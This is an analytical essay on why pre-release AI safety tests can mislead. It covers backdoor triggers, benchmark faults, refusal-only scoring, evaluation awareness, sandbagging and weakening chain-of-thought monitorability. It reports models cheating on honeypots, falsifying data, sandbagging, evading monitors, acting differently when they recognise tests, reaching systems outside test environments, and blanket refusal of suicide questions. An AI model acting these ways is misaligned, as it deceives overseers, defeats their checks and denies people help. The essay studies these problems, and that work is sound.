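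The bound also assumes that testers pick their tests at random. Real testers look for failures, and someone who thinks of snow can test the car on a snowy road. For testers who choose each test based on earlier results, Srivastava proves only a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε). In the example, this is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that no input is more likely than another to be one. This makes triggers, on average, just as rare in real use as in the tests, so the result does not show that a determined search would miss a common harm.

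Srivastava uses cryptography to create a large difference between tests and real use, even when testers search for failures. The construction relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Anyone with the key can trigger the misbehavior every time, while a tester without it has almost no chance of doing so.

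This proof assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that the testers cannot compute the function themselves. If they could, they would pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the model at once. If the testers are that restricted, a long secret password would defeat them just as well. The theorem is most relevant to sabotage, in which someone plants a trigger and later uses it. It provides little evidence that ordinary training would produce such a model.

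Srivastava's more favourable result is for testers who can inspect the model with a probe, a tool that reads its internal activity and reports whether the trigger is present. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggered inputs it identifies plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within r, with probability η of a larger error, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

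(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples of real use and the same number of test samples, however rare the trigger is in the tests. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million samples of each.

The testers must already know how accurate the probe is, which would be difficult if they had never seen the trigger. They also need samples of real use. If they can recognise harm, they can run the model on those samples and average the harm without using the probe. About 18,000 samples would then be enough for the same precision, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava also uses. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the samples of real use rather than from looking inside the model.

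The proof also contains an error. Srivastava's formula for correcting the probe's mistakes is biased when triggers are uncommon. If the same probe is used, a tenth of inputs contain a trigger, and harm is 1 on those inputs and 0 on the others, the formula estimates the harm on triggered inputs at about 0.56 on average instead of 1. The proof may be repairable, but the preprint does not yet establish this guarantee.

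### Can testers extrapolate from the failures they see?

Testers cannot detect Srivastava's triggers until an input sets them off. If real failures build up more gradually, testers can use common failures to estimate how often rare ones occur. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting language models' rare behaviours by extrapolating from the tail of observed behaviours.

Language models suit this approach because they assign a probability to every possible reply. Testers with access to those probabilities can measure how likely a prompt was to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the answer never appeared. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts had a one-in-a-million chance of producing that answer, the most dangerous of 10,000 had a chance of one in 100,000, and the most dangerous of 100,000 had a chance of one in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the most dangerous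 of 10 million prompts would have a chance of one in 100, and the testers could estimate this from only 100,000 prompts.

Software engineers have long used a similar method, the reliability growth model, which predicts how reliable a program will become from the times between its failures as they find and fix its faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

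Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the failure rates of a small program from which experimenters had removed six bugs, then extended it to the reliability that aircraft need. If the line held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testers of language models can forecast further if they can measure the probability of a failure directly instead of waiting for it to happen. They can also check the method by predicting the results of a larger test before they run it. But every forecast assumes that rare behaviour has the same kind of cause as common behaviour. A password planted to trigger the rare behaviour violates this assumption, because prompts without the password would show no rising trend. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in ordinary software, which usually fails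 because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of some measurable stress.

A clean record or a forecast also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new and worse one, and that engineers gain confidence in the fix only by running the program for a long time afterwards. AI developers change their models often. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, cites studies in which further training on a few examples, even harmless ones, removed a model's safety guardrails. If a developer finds a failure on the two-millionth test and retrains the model to correct it, the testers must either start counting again or find another reason to believe the earlier results still apply.

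### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some recent papers go beyond the question of how much testing is needed and argue that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for deciding whether a system is aligned can be sound, complete and tractable for every system. A sound procedure never passes a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A tractable procedure finishes in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

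Part of the argument is that checking even a simple property of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem of this kind quickly, although particular cases may be easy. Agarwal also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs compute. He concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to today's deployed language models, because their memory and numerical precision are finite. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists similar results on how hard verification is and accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

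The other part concerns finite testing. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that respond identically to all of them. A tester who sees only those responses must then give both systems the same verdict. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof does not cover a verifier who can read the system's parameters.

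Agarwal's example shows that the amount of testing needed also depends on what the tester knows. A system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for almost every input, so a tester could run many tests without telling them apart. But a tester who knows the limit needs only one test, because at x = 0.05 the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. Agarwal's general result for this kind of system rules out this shortcut because the limit is chosen after the tester has fixed the inputs. The result therefore applies to a tester who does not know exactly what counts as aligned. That may be realistic for AI, but not knowing what counts as aligned is a different problem from having too few tests.

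The theorem allows procedures that are sound and fast but fail to certify many good systems. Agarwal gives the example of software that certifies a network's behaviour over a limited range of inputs. Developers could accept this restriction and design a system that such software can certify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly claims that no "universal" procedure can certify highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. A proof about procedures that must work for every system does not settle whether someone could verify a particular system built to be verifiable.

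*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines what testers can learn from a model's behaviour when it may be hiding its abilities. If a model cannot distinguish two inputs that require different answers, it gives the same answer to both and must get at least one wrong. But a model that can draw every distinction a weaker model draws could in principle imitate that model exactly. Passing a test therefore gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and no test of behaviour can expose a perfect imitation.

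The last point is nearly true by definition, since two models that always respond alike give a tester nothing to compare. Mahran proves that a perfect imitation exists but not that a real model could find it or carry it out. The proofs also assume that the model keeps no memory between tests. They concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which a model needs for a task but which does not guarantee success. Mahran's framework treats a retrained model as a different agent, so the theorem does not rule out that further training would reveal a hidden ability.

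## Do the tests measure the harm that matters in the world?

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, testers can draw the wrong conclusion because the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Safety can't be observed directly either, so testers have to choose a task to represent it, decide how to score the task, and use the score to support a claim about the world.

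*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that many researchers use to test language models. Candidates may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. It would therefore be wrong to present the score as a measure of mathematical ability, even if the marking was perfect.

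Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% came with any evidence of their validity. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately well. The review covers academic benchmarks rather than the tests that companies and governments run for dangerous capabilities, so it is indirect evidence about those tests.

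Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. (This is broader than the UK government's "evaluation-capability gap".) They give three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Second, even an accurate score does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

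### When the marking is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, was for a time the standard test of models' ability to write software. A model receives a program's code and a description of a fault in it, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies automated checks that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen an older one for bad problems. The company considers tracking such skills an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

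The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit it then ran to find out whether the models or the benchmark was at fault. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

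Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 coding problems they examined. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that the problem did not, so correct solutions failed. One check looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem's description. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

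The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones a model kept failing. OpenAI found errors in 82 problems, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 on its merits, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could repeat the official fix for one problem when given little more than its identification number, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Faulty checks lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and nobody could tell from a score how large either effect was. An assessor who concluded from the slow rise in scores that models' coding skills were levelling off could have been badly wrong.

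OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation. According to NeuronFeed, a technology news site, OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks had faults that could misrepresent a model's performance. Programming should be one of the easier skills to mark, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works.

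### Why a refusal is not always the safe answer

No automated check of that kind can determine whether an answer helped or harmed a troubled person. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe it would be. It warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Many tests instead count how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is much easier to measure.

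Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic's main example of a misleading safety score is a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. Such a model would score well on a test of refusals, but it would not support users or direct them to human help. Anthropic counts refusing to engage with a person in crisis as a failure in itself. In biology and cybersecurity, it recommends that models help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would make an attack easier.

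Anthropic recommends that tests of how a model handles harmful requests also measure how often it rejects harmless ones. This advice comes from the company's experience rather than from an experiment, but the reason for it follows from how the score works. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, and training a model to raise its score will push it towards refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores responses to both kinds of request, using four public evaluations and a new test of whether models still refuse under common attacks. Such an index penalises a model that refuses everything, but it would not by itself show how well a model helps someone in crisis, where the quality of the answer matters more than whether the model gives one.

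Tests that use single questions can also give misleading results. Anthropic notes that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. In another guide, Anthropic advises testers to match the access method and test environment to the risk they want to make claims about. A company therefore has to test its model in long conversations before claiming that it is safe in them.

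### From written tests to a laboratory

Leading language models outperform experts on written biology tests, including questions about how to fix failed experiments. These results raised fears that models could teach novices to make dangerous viruses, but a test of the model alone cannot show whether novices could learn to do this from it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks,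 working without guidance on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a language model.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with language models succeeded, and so did five people without them. The table compares these results with the researchers' assumptions when they planned the trial, and with a survey of subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record.

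| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests overstated the models' value to novices because experts write the questions. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, but novices may be unable to do either. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Two-fifths of the participants who had a model never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

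The trial does not rule out that the models helped. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with models did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

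The models date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and they had only four hours of training in using language models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not give novices the large advantage that forecasters expected, but it is weak evidence about current models and did not study trained biologists.

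Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the biological tests that AI companies run and concluded that they do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible. Tests that measure real-world harm poorly leave more uncertainty about the danger, which may call for more caution.

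Companies have since tried more realistic exercises. The blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of one exercise, in which expert teams had 16 hours to produce a research report with the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants may also have misjudged how much the model helped. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, although the programmers believed the tools were making them more productive.

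Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. thezvi agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed it. Unless a developer decides before the test what result would cross the threshold, it can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

### How people, institutions and scale change the harm

A model's answer usually harms someone only if a person or another program acts on it. Wrong medical advice may do no damage in a hospital where a doctor checks it but seriously harm someone alone at home. A model that can only chat poses different risks from the same model connected to a bank account or laboratory equipment. Users can also sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data, so the results of safety tests in English may not hold for other languages.

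Bengio and colleagues describe two studies of harms that benchmarks missed. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In the other, which examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

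Some effects are so small for each person that no test before release could find them. Suppose a model raises the share of its users who have a problem such as severe loneliness from 10% to 10.1%. If the roughly 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week all used that model, another 700,000 people would have the problem. An experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A developer could hardly recruit that many people without releasing the model.

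Other effects exist only when many people use AI. A test of one model with one user cannot show, for example, whether employers would hire fewer beginners because models can do their work. Such changes can take years, and by then researchers may struggle to find a comparable group of people who do not use AI. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of people who use companion chatbots become lonelier. They call it highly speculative that such individual effects could add up to wider damage to society. Tests before release can do little to confirm or refute that idea.

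### Threats that nobody has thought of

To write a test, someone first has to imagine how things could go wrong and decide what failure would look like. Researchers found, for example, that they could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Anyone could have run this test once they had the idea, but running more tests in the present tense would not have exposed the weakness.

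Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims that support its conclusions about misaligned models. If Anthropic has overlooked a serious route to harm, those conclusions could be wrong even if every test was accurate. Support for the claim has to come from people who look for gaps in the list of tests and from what goes wrong in practice, because better results on those tests cannot support it.

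Testers can reduce the problem by searching for failures more freely, instead of working only from a fixed list. Anthropic's alignment researchers have searched for interesting failures in this way, adjusting the scenarios to the models they were testing. They caution that the failure rates from such a search are only rough, partly because it may miss the version of a scenario most likely to make a particular model fail. The risk also depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there, since it may recognise when it is being tested. A free search can therefore add threats to the list, but it gives testers little idea of how common they are and misses any harm that the searchers do not recognise as harm.

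### What evidence from real use adds, and why it comes late

Defenders of evaluations can reply that tests before release were never meant to be the only check on safety. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), on the OECD's website for AI policy, recommends testing throughout a system's life to catch differences between controlled conditions and the real world. Developers and governments can also run field trials, monitor models after release and collect reports of incidents.

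Field trials such as Hong and colleagues' can show what people achieve with a model, but newer models may be released before the results are. The laboratory work in that trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the participants had finished. A larger trial would have been more informative, but at the low success rate observed, it would have needed more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so even a field trial has to use a substitute task, and someone must argue that it resembles the dangerous one.

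Monitoring after release covers real users at full scale, including those who use the model in ways its developer never planned. But it can begin only once people are exposed to the risk. A developer can read a conversation but seldom learns what the user did next, and outside researchers have limited access to the data. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor people who run their own copies.

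Incident reports can reveal threats that no one had listed. But someone must first notice that something has gone wrong, trace it to an AI system and report it. This can be slow even for a developer with complete records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found them by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Several governments have created systems for reporting AI incidents, but Bengio and colleagues consider these too new to judge.

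Incident reports also leave out the many uses in which nothing went wrong, so estimating how often a harm occurs also requires data on total use. The reports can still improve later tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described using recorded and simulated incidents to check its systems for monitoring AI agents.

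A delay in getting evidence matters more when the harm can't be undone. If a chatbot gives some users bad advice, its developer can retrain or withdraw it once the evidence arrives, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen that has begun to spread. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

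## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

Many models can now recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they do. Waiting for evidence from real use therefore matters more. Averaging the results of repeated tests can reduce random error, but it does not correct for this change in behaviour. Repeated tests only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests, which may not be how it behaves with users.

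Suppose a model does something harmful once in 1,000 real uses, and just as often in tests it mistakes for real use, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see the harm on average only once in 10,000 tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need about 30,000 tests instead of 3,000. They will also underestimate its frequency tenfold, however many tests they run, unless they know how often the model recognises a test. If it recognises every test, they will never see the harm.

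Testers may also overestimate the danger, because a model that takes a situation for a test may do things it would not do if it expected real consequences.

People often confuse three claims: that a model recognises tests, that this changes its behaviour, and that it deliberately does badly on them. To find out whether a model recognises tests, researchers can give it a mixture of tests and real conversations and see whether it tells them apart. To show that recognising a test changes its behaviour, they have to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the rest of the task the same, because a model that mentions a test and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is even harder to prove. They must show that the model could do the task and that it underperformed on purpose, rather than by misreading the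 question or making some other mistake.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a record came from an evaluation. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. A 2025 study that Li and colleagues built on had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

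These scores are probably an upper limit on how often models recognise tests in practice, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That reasoning assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the material, because every model, whichever company made it, judged records produced by Claude models to be more like real use. The study therefore partly measured sensitivity to writing style.

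Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought and count how often it mentions, without prompting, that it is being tested. This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of being tested.

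Training can make a system considerably more aware that it is being tested. In a September 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its tests after training meant only to improve its capabilities, so a developer may produce this behaviour without intending to.

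The trend has continued in 2026. Anthropic reported significantly more written awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The measurements are not always consistent. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), describes two measures of awareness that moved in opposite directions, of which Anthropic believed the one that rose.

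### Does recognition change what a model does?

One way to see whether this changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes such an experiment, using a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

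peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. A further observation is more troubling. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did exploit flaws in a task from an ordinary benchmark, and peralice's impression was that outside the honeypots it lied and took advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, someone who judged the model by the honeypots alone would have overrated its honesty.

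OpenAI found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and at similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

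The models' behavior seemed to depend most on what they thought the test measured. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, possibly because they then mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only roughly, and they did not control what the models guessed, so the guess may not have caused the difference. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always improves a model's results.

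The AI Security Institute met the same difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If the model attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. The Institute had not yet determined how much suspecting a simulation influenced Astra.

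For a more direct experiment, researchers with access to a model's internals can identify a pattern of activity that accompanies recognition of a test, suppress it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. With the pattern suppressed, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. Anthropic's earlier experiment on Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, also produced a modest rise in cooperation with misuse and limited effects elsewhere.

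This is mildly reassuring, because if the models had behaved well mainly because they recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should have exposed worse behaviour. But the experiment works only if Anthropic found the right pattern. Researchers look for it by comparing a model's activity in tests with its activity elsewhere, and the difference could include a general wariness of suspicious requests. Suppressing that wariness might make a model more helpful to a criminal even if its good behaviour never depended on awareness of tests. The model might also still recognise the test in a way that the suppressed pattern does not capture.

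Anthropic has since tried to measure how often awareness affects a choice. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored evidence from the model's internal activity for each transcript of an automated audit. A score of at least 6 out of 10 meant that the evidence connected awareness of a test to something the model did, and 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's other results upwards or downwards.

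Outside testers may be unable to reach a conclusion when a system can tell that it is being tested. Apollo decided in early 2026 that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. It had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it had three days to test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

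Apollo's caution seems justified. The fall from 36% to 0.17% is far too large to be chance, so the two models do behave differently in this task. But the improvement could come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both. Apollo could not compare how aware the two models were of being tested, because it did not have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

### Can testers catch a model that underperforms on purpose?

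If a model holds back in a test of dangerous capabilities, which is known as sandbagging, its developer could release it with too few safeguards. The AI Security Institute ran an exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic to find out whether testers would notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were benign, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

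The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and this time it classified two correctly, compared with the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

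Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The second team still did badly because the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a problem for detecting deception, but the score after training is still the better estimate of what a model can do, whatever the reason for the improvement.

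The training examples had to come from the test in question, because training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, did not reliably remove the sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart's objection about missing examples therefore still applies to the most dangerous tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. All the tests had clear right answers, and the exercise involved too few models (ten, counting a practice round) and too few teams of detectors (one) to provide error rates. Further training does not help in the same way with tests of propensity, because it may change the tendency that the testers want to measure.

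The exercise may have been too hard in one respect. The first team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to underperform might leave a record of that decision in its chain of thought, where a monitor could find it.

### Why is written reasoning becoming less informative?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is worrying because a system may be able to tell that it is being tested. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitoring system, usually another AI model, can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared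 longer pieces of reasoning of the same length, the difference mostly disappeared, but it persisted in a few tests.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI gave models ordinary problems and told them how to format their reasoning, such as by using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly equal length, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can follow these harmless instructions may be able to shape its reasoning for other purposes. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations, Astra could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

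OpenAI had asked for that behaviour, so the result shows a capability, not a propensity. The company found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. In tests of sabotage, a sensitive monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. Access to actions helps much less in detecting sandbagging, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model gave it deliberately or by mistake.

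The decline also makes awareness harder to measure. OpenAI and Apollo both measure it by counting remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought. If the next model makes half as many, it may be recognising fewer tests or writing less down, and the count can't show which.

OpenAI has not explained the change. It is fairly confident that its training did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and it doubts that the model's architecture made the difference. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes outside experts who were still worried by reports that Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a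 model's reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

### Can testers build a test that models do not recognise?

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic, but they have to keep rebuilding them. OpenAI says that newer models more easily notice inconsistent responses from tools, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that one generation of models may take an environment for real and the next may identify it as artificial. Tests for serious misbehaviour are especially hard to disguise because they have to offer a temptation that would be unusual in ordinary work,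 such as an unguarded password beside an impossible task.

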